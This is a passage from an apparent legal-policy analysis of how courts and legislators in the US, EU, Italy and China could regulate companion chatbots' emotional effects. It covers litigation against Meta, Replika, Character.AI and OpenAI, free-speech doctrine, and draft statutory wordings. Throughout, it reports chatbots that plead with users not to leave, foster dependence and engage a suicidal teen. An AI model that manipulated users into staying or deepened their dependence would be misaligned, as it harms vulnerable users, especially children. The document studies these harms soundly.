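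The distinction between design and content is workable for autoplay, which starts the next video whatever it contains. It is also somewhat artificial, because people keep scrolling through an endless feed only if it has content they want to see. The appeals court may decide that the two can't be separated as neatly as Kaley's lawyers argued. Meta has said it expects to win.

Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot. If jurors had to ignore a companion chatbot's messages, they could still consider its notifications and memory, but not a message pleading with the user to stay. However, the company would have a weaker claim to Section 230's protection for those messages because its own model generated them, though the protection might still cover a character description that a user wrote. A plaintiff suing a chatbot company may therefore have less need to keep content out of the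 case, although free speech law could cause separate difficulties.

### New Mexico's verdict against Meta

New Mexico's case against Meta relied instead on the state's Unfair Practices Act. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated the act and ordered it to pay $375 million. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the jury applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each young user, so the total is equivalent to 75,000 such penalties.

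The Act prohibits misleading statements that may deceive someone, even if no one is deceived. It also prohibits "unconscionable" practices, which include taking advantage of a person's inexperience or lack of capacity to a grossly unfair degree. The second prohibition could apply to a companion chatbot that exploits a child's loneliness, and it doesn't require the state to show that the child couldn't have avoided the harm. But it requires detriment and a connection with a sale or similar transaction, which the maker of a free chatbot would probably dispute.

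Expert testimony on causation mattered less than in Los Angeles because the state sought penalties, not compensation for one injured child. The state could concentrate on what Meta knew and what it told the public. It pointed to Meta's 2016 decision to let an algorithm control its feeds to maximize engagement. The state said the result was addiction, which Meta called "problematic use".

Internal warnings were important here too. Witnesses testified that Meta encrypted chats by default although staff had warned that this would make it harder to investigate people who prey on children, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* cites documents showing that users could report an account 16 times for predatory behaviour before Meta banned it. Such records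 are strong evidence of what a company tolerated, but they have little to do with compulsive use.

Jurors in New Mexico, unlike those in Los Angeles, heard about harmful material on the platforms, including images of child sexual abuse. That evidence is relevant if the question is whether Meta misled people about safety, because jurors can't judge its assurances without knowing what was on the platforms. But it also makes the verdict a poor precedent for an effect-based standard, because nobody can tell how much of the $375 million, if any, the jury would have awarded for compulsive use alone.

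The state also asked for an injunction forcing Meta to change its platforms. The judge had not ruled on the request when Chambers described the case, and noted that such an order would raise free speech questions. Riley reports in *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* that Meta has said it will appeal the verdict, as it has done in Los Angeles.

A group of other states is suing Meta in federal court. In a 2026 order in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, the judge noted that neither side had identified the actual statements behind the states' deception claims, and ordered the states to do so before trial. A general impression that a company called its product safe isn't enough, so an investigator who wants to use a chatbot company's assurances against it should save the exact wording and the date.

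### Italy's orders against Replika

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' personal data. This is the best-known action against an AI companion, and it did not depend on proving any emotional effect. The Garante cited press reports and its own tests, which found no real age check. The app asked new users for their name, email address and gender, and did not block people who said they were children.

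Luka promoted Replika as a way to improve users' mood and wellbeing, and the Garante thought that a product affecting mood could increase the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. But the Garante did not compare Replika users with anyone else or measure whether they became dependent. Its legal objections were that Luka had not properly explained its use of data and had no valid legal basis for processing children's data. Luka could not rely on a contract with children, because minors in Italy generally can't make one.

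The Garante conditionally suspended the order later in 2023. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data at the time of the original order, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it did not verify users' ages although it said it excluded minors. Further tests showed that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

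This is the firmest result in any of the chatbot cases, and data protection law made it much easier to reach. An official can establish that an app has no age check by creating an account, without needing an expert to say whether a companion caused or relieved someone's loneliness. But a company could comply with the whole decision and still sell adults a companion that begs them not to leave. The order also coincided with changes to Replika's behaviour that left some users grieving, so enforcement can affect users emotionally even when it doesn't take emotional effects into account.

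### Two proceedings at the FTC

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that Luka, the app's developer, advertised it with misleading testimonials and unsupported claims about its health benefits. They also alleged that Luka designed companions to make users emotionally dependent, for instance by sending intimate messages early on and by offering paid upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations.

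The advertising allegations would be much easier to prove than those about Luka's offers, because investigators could compare each advertising claim with the research Luka cited for it. To prove the allegations about the offers, they would need Luka's records of how people responded, preferably including an A/B test of the offers' timing. Because the offers lead to payments, investigators could use the methods that worked against Amazon.

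Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and the agency doesn't have to answer. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against Luka, Replika's maker. The complaint is therefore useful as a list of practices to investigate, but shouldn't be cited as evidence that Replika did any of them.

In September 2025 the FTC began a broader inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after release. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

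These questions suit an effect-based standard well. If a company has compared a clingy version of its chatbot with a reserved one, the inquiry might uncover the results. A company that has never measured the harm would have to say so, which would also be informative.

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry. Such studies can take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and released its report in September 2024. It can use what it learns to start an enforcement case before it publishes a report. But an order to supply information is weaker evidence than even an allegation, because the FTC hasn't said that any of the seven companies did anything wrong.

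### State cases against Character.AI

The Texas attorney general began investigating Character.AI in December 2024 over children's privacy and safety, and in August 2025 began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" replies, though the letter has no legal force by itself.

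Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, apparently the first state to do so. It alleged that the company violated the state's consumer protection and data privacy laws and exposed children to sexual material, encouragement of self-harm and psychological manipulation. The claim covers both what the chatbots said and how the company designed and marketed them.

It makes sense for Kentucky to bring a broad case, because the court could reject the manipulation theory and still find that the company misled parents. But the breadth makes the case less useful as a test of emotional effects, since a win or settlement may rest entirely on sexual content or weak age checks. The case could serve as a precedent on manipulation only if a judge ruled separately on that issue, and no such ruling has become public.

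### The deaths and the settlements

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become intensely attached to one of the app's characters. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents Kaley, also represented Garcia, and the two cases used similar arguments about addictive design.

Garcia had months of her son's conversations and could compare them with changes in the rest of his life, which is evidence that research trials of chatbots lack. She alleged that he withdrew from his family, left his basketball team, did worse at school and looked for other ways to reach the app when his parents took away his phone. If her allegations are true, his behavior would meet even a strict definition of emotional dependence.

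Such evidence would still not settle what caused the death of Garcia's son, because he might already have been ill when he turned to the chatbot. Garcia would have needed an expert to explain why the chatbot was a substantial factor in his death in particular, and the company's expert would have examined everything else in his life.

In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She accepted that the app could be a product for claims about defects in its design, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, she ruled only on legal questions and made no finding on whether the chatbot harmed anyone.

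Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and others that families had brought in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not publish the terms. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because a trial would be expensive, or because a jury would hear from a grieving parent and see the company's internal messages. The settlements therefore don't show how likely a court would be to blame a chatbot for a death.

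In November 2025, while the families' lawsuits were still pending, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits may have influenced this decision, but it is impossible to say how much, because the company also faced pressure from regulators and legislators. The change is not an admission that the earlier version was unlawful, since companies often improve safety without conceding legal fault.

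A lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates how the parties might argue about causation if a chatbot case reached a jury. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued the company that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in his conversations, about six times as often as he had, and that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI responded that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

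Both sides counted messages from the same logs. The parents' figures are evidence that OpenAI could have noticed the danger, and the company's are evidence that its safeguards did something. Neither count can show what would have happened if the chatbot had behaved differently, which is what a jury would have to decide.

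## Whether free speech law allows a rule based on emotional effect

A chatbot company that loses on the evidence can still argue that the rule is unconstitutional. The First Amendment limits American governments' power to restrict speech, and a chatbot affects its users mostly through what it says. A rule against making users feel unable to leave may therefore restrict what a chatbot can say, even if it lists no forbidden words.

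### Rules that depend on how listeners react

The main difficulty comes from two Supreme Court cases about protest. *Boos v. Barry* (1988) concerned a Washington, D.C. law against displaying signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they tended to bring that country's government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". The government said it was protecting diplomats' dignity, not suppressing an opinion. Courts sometimes apply a less strict test to laws aimed at the "secondary effects" of speech, such as crime around adult cinemas. But Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the emotional impact of speech on its audience is not a secondary effect. Congestion outside the embassy would have been a secondary effect, because a crowd can block the entrance regardless of what is written on its signs.

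Only two other justices joined that part of O'Connor's opinion, but a majority adopted the principle in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992). A Georgia county's ordinance let an official charge up to $1,000 a day for a parade permit, depending on how much policing the event would need. The official therefore had to predict how angrily people would respond to the marchers' message. The Court struck down the ordinance by five votes to four, holding that listeners' reaction to speech "is not a content-neutral basis for regulation".

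A regulator applying an effect-based standard would have to make a similar prediction about how users respond to "Please don't leave, I need you!" It could say its concern is lost sleep or dependence, not sadness. In *American Booksellers v. Hudnut* (1985), a federal appeals court rejected a comparable argument for an Indianapolis ordinance against pornography. The judges accepted that the pornography contributed to discrimination and violence, but wrote that these effects "depend on mental intermediation", meaning they came about through what viewers thought. A plea that keeps a user awake also works through what the user thinks.

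The comparison with the protest cases is imperfect because officials could have used those laws to silence unpopular political opinions, and a chatbot that begs someone not to log off isn't expressing a political opinion. American law also has rules that depend partly on how speech affects a listener, including those against fraud and harassment by debt collectors. But these exceptions are narrow, and the Supreme Court has been very reluctant to add new ones.

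### How much evidence each test requires

The outcome of a free speech case often depends on which test, or level of scrutiny, the judge applies.

| Test | When it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The rule targets speech for its subject or message | A compelling interest, and a restriction narrowly tailored to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule is content-neutral, or burdens speech only incidentally | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary |
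| Commercial speech test | The rule restricts lawful, truthful speech that proposes a sale | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, with a reasonable fit between the two |
| Disclosure test | The rule makes a seller state factual, uncontroversial information | A reasonable connection to the government's interest, without an undue burden |
| Rational basis | The rule does not restrict protected speech | A legitimate interest and a rational connection to it |

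*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how much evidence strict scrutiny requires. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, relying on psychological studies that linked the games to aggression. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that nearly all the research was correlational and did not prove that the games made minors act aggressively. At best, he wrote, it linked the games to "minuscule" effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing.

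California argued that its legislature could make a reasonable prediction from competing studies. The majority replied that courts allow such predictions under intermediate scrutiny, but that under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty and "ambiguous proof will not suffice". It also noted that one of the state's experts had found similar effects from cartoons, which California had not restricted. The majority rejected the argument that games differ because players take part in them, since good books also draw readers in. A state defending a chatbot law will probably have to explain why a conversation is different.

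Chatbot researchers have better evidence of causation than California did, because the goodbye experiments and the month-long trials assigned people at random. But the goodbye experiments measured extra seconds of chatting, and the trials found small changes in attachment and no clear harm to health. A court could easily call those effects minuscule too. On current evidence, a state's rule would probably fail strict scrutiny unless it was confined to a much more serious and better documented harm.

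A content-neutral law can still fail intermediate scrutiny. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept most people at least 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. A majority thought the law was content-neutral but found that the state had not seriously tried measures that restricted less speech. A legislature that wants to regulate chatbots should therefore record which milder measures it considered and why they would not work.

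### Calling the rule product regulation

One reply is that the state is regulating a product, as it regulates cars or toys. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that if a government may restrict a physical product or service, it may also restrict the digital counterpart. This argument works well for a hidden cancel button but is less convincing when the alleged defect is a sentence the AI writes.

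The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder to defend a rule based on emotional effect as a regulation of conduct rather than speech. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and said it was regulating treatment. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, objected that the state was regulating her speech. Eight of the nine justices agreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that her words did not become conduct "just because the State may call it that". Under that reasoning, a legislature could not turn a chatbot's emotional plea into conduct by calling it an "engagement feature".

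The ruling still leaves regulators some room. The worst defect of Colorado's law was that it favoured one view, allowing counsellors to support a client's identity but not to help change it. In a separate opinion, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a law that regulated the content of treatment without taking a side would raise "a different and more difficult question". A ban on chatbots pleading with users to stay takes no side in a public debate, though a company might object that the ban lets its chatbot encourage users to leave but not to stay.

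The majority also contrasted Colorado's law with malpractice claims, in which patients must prove that a breach of duty injured them. Such demanding requirements can leave "breathing room for protected speech". A chatbot rule that required proof of actual injury would have the same advantage. A rule that covered likely effects would let a regulator act before anyone is hurt, but it would mostly lack that advantage and so be more vulnerable to a free speech challenge.

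The First Amendment may protect speech even when it causes proven distress. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a jury awarded damages to a marine's father over a hateful picket near his son's funeral. An appeals court set the award aside, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision, mainly because the signs addressed public issues. The Court added that speech on purely private matters has less protection. An AI companion's plea to one user is about as private as speech can be, so the case is a weaker obstacle to regulating it.

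The product argument is strongest when money is involved. If a chatbot pleads with someone cancelling a subscription, its words are part of a sale, so a court would probably apply the commercial speech test. Misleading commercial speech has no protection. In a free conversation, such a plea usually doesn't propose a sale. The company's profit motive would not make it commercial speech, since newspapers and film studios also seek profit.

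Arkansas tried something close to a pure effect-based standard for social media, and a judge blocked it. Act 901 prohibited designs, algorithms and features that companies knew would have certain harmful effects. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *Arkansas' Latest Attempt at Censorship Is Blocked Again* lists drug purchases, eating disorders and suicide among those effects. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that the judge found the law "prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech" compared with what it could legitimately cover. The law failed at this preliminary stage even though it required companies to know of the harm and named harms much graver than staying in a chat.

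The plaintiff, NetChoice, is a trade group that includes Google and Meta. It also challenged Arkansas's Act 900, which prohibits practices "to evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors, according to Conduit News' *Internet group files another federal suit over Arkansas social media laws* (2025). A chatbot law that copied that phrase would probably face a similar lawsuit.

### Regulating the moment after a goodbye

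A legislature could instead regulate when a chatbot speaks, regardless of its message. Governments can impose content-neutral limits on the time, place and manner of speech, such as a volume limit for concerts in a park. Here, the rule would bar a chatbot from prolonging a conversation after the user has said goodbye.

The rule would probably not be content-based merely because an official has to read the exchange to tell whether the user said goodbye. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a city could treat signs differently depending on whether they advertised something on the same premises, even though someone had to read them to find out. But deciding whether a reply "prolongs" a conversation requires more judgement than reading a sign, and the more an official must interpret the reply, the weaker the comparison becomes.

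Courts have blocked other rules about timing. In February 2026 a judge blocked Virginia's daily limits on minors' use of social media, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time‑Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026). A federal judge in California stopped the state from limiting when social media companies could send notifications to children, partly because other services, such as sports websites, could still send them at the same hours. A goodbye rule that covers companion apps but exempts general assistants, where most of the emotional use takes place, could be blocked for a similar reason.

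The goodbye rule has one advantage over both of those laws because the user has already chosen to leave. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let people stop a company from sending them mail they considered sexually provocative. It held that nobody has a right to press even "good" ideas on an unwilling recipient. The government was only enforcing people's own decisions about what to read. A rule that enforces a user's goodbye could rely on the same reasoning if the goodbye is sincere.

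### Whether a chatbot's words count as speech

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output has First Amendment protection. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to make that assumption in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Legal Newsline quotes her as writing that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech. She suggested that the technology might differ from books, films and video games, which clearly have protection.

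Her ruling is a weak basis for a statute. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points to the words "at this stage" in the judge's heading, which left the question open. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to the Free Speech Center. That right could matter more than the company's own, because it doesn't depend on whether software can be a speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail from abroad without deciding whether the foreign governments that sent it had any rights.

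Several free speech advocates think Conway was wrong. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises her for doubting that characters who answer people in words are producing speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), calls her analysis "cursory" and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that control over AI output would let a government distort how people understand the past and present. That danger is real for a chatbot that discusses politics, and a court is unlikely to create a rule that protects only a chatbot's political answers.

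Regulators have a better but narrower argument, which comes from cases about feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that platforms express themselves when they apply their own content standards. The majority said it was not addressing feeds that respond "solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it leaves moderation decisions to an AI.

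California's law on "addictive feeds" soon tested the question that *Moody* left open. It prohibits platforms from showing these feeds to users they know are minors without parental consent. With some exceptions, a feed counts as addictive if it selects or ranks users' posts using information about the person viewing them. The definition doesn't mention addiction. The legislature cited concerns about sleep and depression in its findings, but the rule itself essentially regulates feed design.

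In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, declined to block the feed rules as a whole. It described a range of feeds, from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences. The court found that NetChoice had not shown the law to be mostly unconstitutional across that range. But it blocked a requirement that platforms hide "like" counts from minors by default, because the rule singled out speech by its content. A chatbot's count of consecutive days of use might get the same protection, since it also conveys information.

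Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately. Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August 2026 that they had not shown their feeds were expressive (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). The companies use models that predict, for example, whether someone will comment on a video or finish it. Davila called the resulting feeds "a mirror" of the user's interests. He reasoned that removing hate speech reflects a platform's judgment that it is bad, whereas showing a user cat videos reflects no opinion about cats. He also concluded that choosing to maximise engagement did not express a message, even though employees made that choice.

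Chatbots fall on both sides of Davila's distinction. If a company trains its companion on whatever keeps people talking and the companion learns to plead with users to stay, nobody at the company chose that message, just as nobody chooses the posts that an engagement-driven feed promotes. But a chatbot composes its own sentences rather than selecting other people's posts. Many companies also write instructions about their chatbot's character and values, and these instructions look more like the content standards that *Moody* protects.

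The company could best claim the plea as its own expression by showing that its staff meant the companion to sound needy, but a regulator would want to prove the same thing in a case based on intent. If the company says the behaviour was an accident of training, it weakens its own free speech defence, though its users could still claim a right to hear the plea.

### How much further a law can go for children

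States have more freedom to protect minors, but *Brown* rejected a general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. The main exception is sexual material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to see such material and the law burdened adults only incidentally. The ruling should help a state keep children away from sexual chatbots. Because affection isn't obscene, the ruling offers much less support for a rule against a companion chatbot telling a child it missed them.

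Lower courts disagree about how much further states can go. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, who criticize such laws on Techdirt, blame the decision on "moral panic". In March the Ninth Circuit had partly lifted a block on a separate California child safety law, finding that NetChoice had not shown it would probably defeat the requirement to estimate users' ages (Bloomberg Government, *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed*, 2026).

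Virginia and California both restricted how long minors could spend online, but Virginia lost in court and California succeeded. California's limit, one hour a day unless a parent changes it, applies only to personalised feeds, and Davila stressed that children could still search for anything on the platform. A law on AI companions modelled on California's would restrict a particular feature, such as unprompted messages, and leave the child free to start a conversation.

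A rule that protects only minors also requires companies to find out which users are minors. Vermont's new design law imposes a duty of care based on how design and data use affect minors, so it is one of the existing laws closest to an effect-based standard. NetChoice sued in November 2026, before the law took effect. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the challenge centres on age checks, which the group says would make websites collect sensitive data from everyone. The court could therefore block the law without ruling on whether the duty of care is constitutional.

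### Challenges to chatbot laws so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a free speech challenge to a law specifically about companion chatbots. FIRE argues that New York's companion law and similar bills repeat what states tried with social media, where judges blocked many of the rules. The comparison is fair for warnings and age checks, but the social media cases did not involve a service that writes its own messages.

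In the closest AI case with a result, a federal judge refused in September 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualised pictures of people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found the balance of interests strongly favoured the state. The case suggests that judges won't block a law merely because it regulates AI output. It offers little guidance on an AI's pleas for users to stay, because a fake nude picture harms the person it depicts, whether or not it affects the emotions of whoever requested it.

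### One rule written three ways

Suppose a state wants to stop chatbots from holding on to users who are trying to leave. It could regulate the chatbot's words:

> A chatbot may not tell a user that it needs them or will suffer if they leave.

This version is content-based on its face, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The state would have to justify banning the plea while allowing "I want to say one more thing", which kept people in the conversation longer in the goodbye experiment. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court treated that kind of gap as a reason to doubt a law's purpose.

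A rule that requires speech instead of banning it may still violate free speech law. A notice that the user is talking to software is factual and should usually be upheld. A warning that AI companions damage mental health is more open to challenge. In November 2025 NetChoice won an injunction against Colorado's requirement that social media companies tell minors about health effects, after a judge found that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). A year later NetChoice sued New York over that state's warning labels (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026).

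The state could also regulate a feature:

> Every chatbot must have a button that ends the conversation at once. After a user presses it, the chatbot must not send anything until the user returns.

This version is the most likely to survive a free speech challenge. It applies equally to a plea, a joke and a reminder to save a document, and an official can check compliance without reading messages or predicting anyone's reaction. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The state could cite the audit in which companion apps responded manipulatively to more than a third of goodbyes, and the experiment in which many of the people who kept writing said again that they wanted to leave. The burden on speech is small, because anyone who wants a farewell can type one instead of pressing the button.

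The state would still have to be careful how it justified the law. In *McCullen*, the Court said a law would not be content-neutral if it were concerned with the direct impact of speech on its audience, so a preamble about sparing users from guilt would give a company its best argument against the law. The state would be safer saying that the law protects a choice the user has already made, and applying it to general assistants as well as companions.

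Finally, the state could regulate the effect:

> A company may not answer a goodbye in a way that is likely to keep users longer than they intended.

This rule may be the best policy of the three, because it covers the plea, the hook and whatever a chatbot learns to say next. It is also the most vulnerable to a challenge under *Forsyth County*, because it makes a reply unlawful based on how listeners respond. A company could also argue that the rule is too vague, because it can't know which replies are legal until it has tested them. The rule would be more likely to survive if the state limited it to replies that obstruct a purchase or cancellation, where consumer law already applies, or required proof of a serious injury. Either change would exclude the free, harmless-looking conversation that the rule was meant to cover.

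The button's main weakness is that it does nothing for people who never press it. Someone who types "goodnight" would still get the plea, and someone who has become dependent may not want to leave. In the United States, the rule easiest to defend in court therefore protects people mainly from short-term pressure rather than gradual dependence.

### How European courts would weigh the same rule

European courts, by contrast, do not automatically apply a stricter test to a rule that depends on listeners' reactions. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to give and receive information and ideas, but allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for aims such as protecting health or other people's rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar proportionality test. Courts ask whether the rule serves a legitimate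 aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit.

Commercial speech usually gets less protection than political speech, and legislators can restrict it without the kind of proof that *Brown* required. In *Neptune Distribution* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice upheld limits on a mineral water company's claims about its water's low sodium content. The court accepted that legislators may act against a possible health risk before they know how serious it is. On that basis, the existing chatbot trials could support a modest rule, even though they haven't shown clear harm to health.

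The end button would pass this test easily, and the off switch in the Digital Fairness Act probably would too, because both leave adults free to keep the companion they want. A ban on affectionate chatbots for adults would be much harder to justify, because many users value the affection, some studies have found short-term benefits, and an off switch would be less restrictive. A court would probably accept stricter limits for children. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's seizure of a schoolbook that gave frank advice about sex, although it also held that free expression covers ideas that offend or shock.

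An effect-based standard may also be too vague under European human rights law. Since *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights has required a restriction to be precise enough for people to foresee, to a reasonable degree, what the law forbids. The KIDS Act's phrase "likely to create emotional dependencies" may not meet that requirement without further guidance, because a provider can't easily tell how much warmth or memory would make a child dependent. The court doesn't demand certainty, so official examples and a definition of dependency might be enough.

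## Wording a rule about emotional dependence

Lawmakers have tried several wordings, including the European phrase "likely to create emotional dependencies". *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of twelve American states, and China has national rules. In most of these texts, lawmakers express concern about dependence or manipulation, but very few of the texts make a company liable for causing either.

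| Text | Operative wording | What decides a breach |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules | Alert users who show signs of excessive dependence | Whether the provider gave the alert |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposal) | "likely to create emotional dependencies" | Likely effect |
| Connecticut | "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" listed interactions | Capability |
| California, SB 243 | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Missing notices and safeguards (capability only decides who is covered) |
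| Youth AI Privacy Act (US Senate bill) | Features designed to create compulsive use | Intent |
| New York, S9051B | "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy", and eleven other items | Mostly the chatbot's output |
| Washington | Reasonable measures against manipulative engagement of minors | Precautions against listed techniques |
| California, SB 1119 | Reasonable measures against "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support" and 13 other behaviours | Precautions against listed behaviours |

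### Users who already show signs of dependence

Only the Chinese rules depend on an effect that has already appeared in the user. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services offering "sustained emotional interaction" (杨, 2026, *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*). They exempt customer service, education and other task-oriented tools. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addictive behaviour, the provider must display a noticeable alert that the content comes from AI. It must also send a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

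Because the effect triggers only a notice, a mistaken diagnosis does little harm to the user or the company, so the vague word "signs" is easier to accept than it would be in a rule with heavy fines. But a provider could send every notice on time and still have thousands of dependent users, most of whom presumably know, as Weizenbaum's secretary did, that they are talking to software.

The Chinese rule about leaving is stronger. When a user asks to stop, the service must stop immediately, and the provider may not continue the interaction to obstruct the user. This design rule would cover every manipulative reply in the goodbye experiments, including the curiosity hook, without anyone having to measure the replies' effects.

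Some companies did more than the rules seem to require. According to 杨, the companies behind the AI services Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended their customisable characters, including virtual romantic partners and recreations of dead people. They may have decided that the characters weren't worth the work of monitoring them for dependence.

### Dependence that is likely

Article 14 of the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* (17 September 2026) would apply to AI companions and to "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. Roeingh notes that the distinction has little legal significance because the same duties would apply to both. Regulators should therefore not need to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion.

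Providers would have to assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. This exemption is odd because the harm develops over months. EU law generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, and a company with 40 staff can run a companion app that reaches many children.

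A provider would breach Article 14 by simulating a relationship in a way likely to create dependence, but "likely" has at least two meanings. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm chatbot raised the share of people showing signs of dependency from roughly 21% to 25%. That chatbot would be lawful if "likely" means that a given user will probably become dependent, but unlawful if it means that the design will probably make some additional users dependent.

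Legislators could settle this by naming the users, the period and the comparison. For example, the Act could prohibit a feature that is "likely, over six months of ordinary use, to make appreciably more users of any age group emotionally dependent than the same service without it". Judges would still have to interpret "appreciably", and the Act would have to define dependence, but a provider would at least know which experiment to run.

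Roeingh also objects that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how developers train their models, although training can produce the warmth that worries the Commission. This gap is probably less serious than it looks, because the Article covers "system behaviors" as well as design features. A provider would therefore be responsible for a clingy chatbot whether an engineer wrote that behavior into its instructions or the model learned it in training.

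Other parts of the Article are ordinary design rules. Social networks, video platforms and games would not be allowed to activate a chatbot automatically for minors or display it prominently, and opting out would have to be easy. Officials could check these rules quickly, so early enforcement would probably focus on them.

The *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a proposed California ballot measure, would have prohibited manipulative design that "would create emotional dependence" in minors. "Would" sounds more certain than "likely", and a company could argue that nobody can be certain how a particular child will react.

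### Capability and intent

Connecticut's law forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, point out that other states mostly require reasonable measures to prevent such interactions. Connecticut's definition covers any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", so it includes general assistants.

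Under this wording, a company has to find out before release what users can make its chatbot do. The company can breach the rule by offering the chatbot to minors, even if the chatbot has not yet sent anyone a harmful message. Because a persistent user can get a language model to write almost anything, the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is nearly the only limit on what the rule covers.

California almost adopted a similar test. California State Assembly's *AB 1064* (2025) would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit interactions, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might amount to a complete ban for minors.

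Both tests concern what a chatbot is capable of writing or doing, not its effect on users, so neither requires asking whether the chatbot could make a child dependent.

California's first companion law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), uses capability only to determine which products it covers. It applies to systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, which could include a general assistant. Operators must tell known minors that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. They also need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

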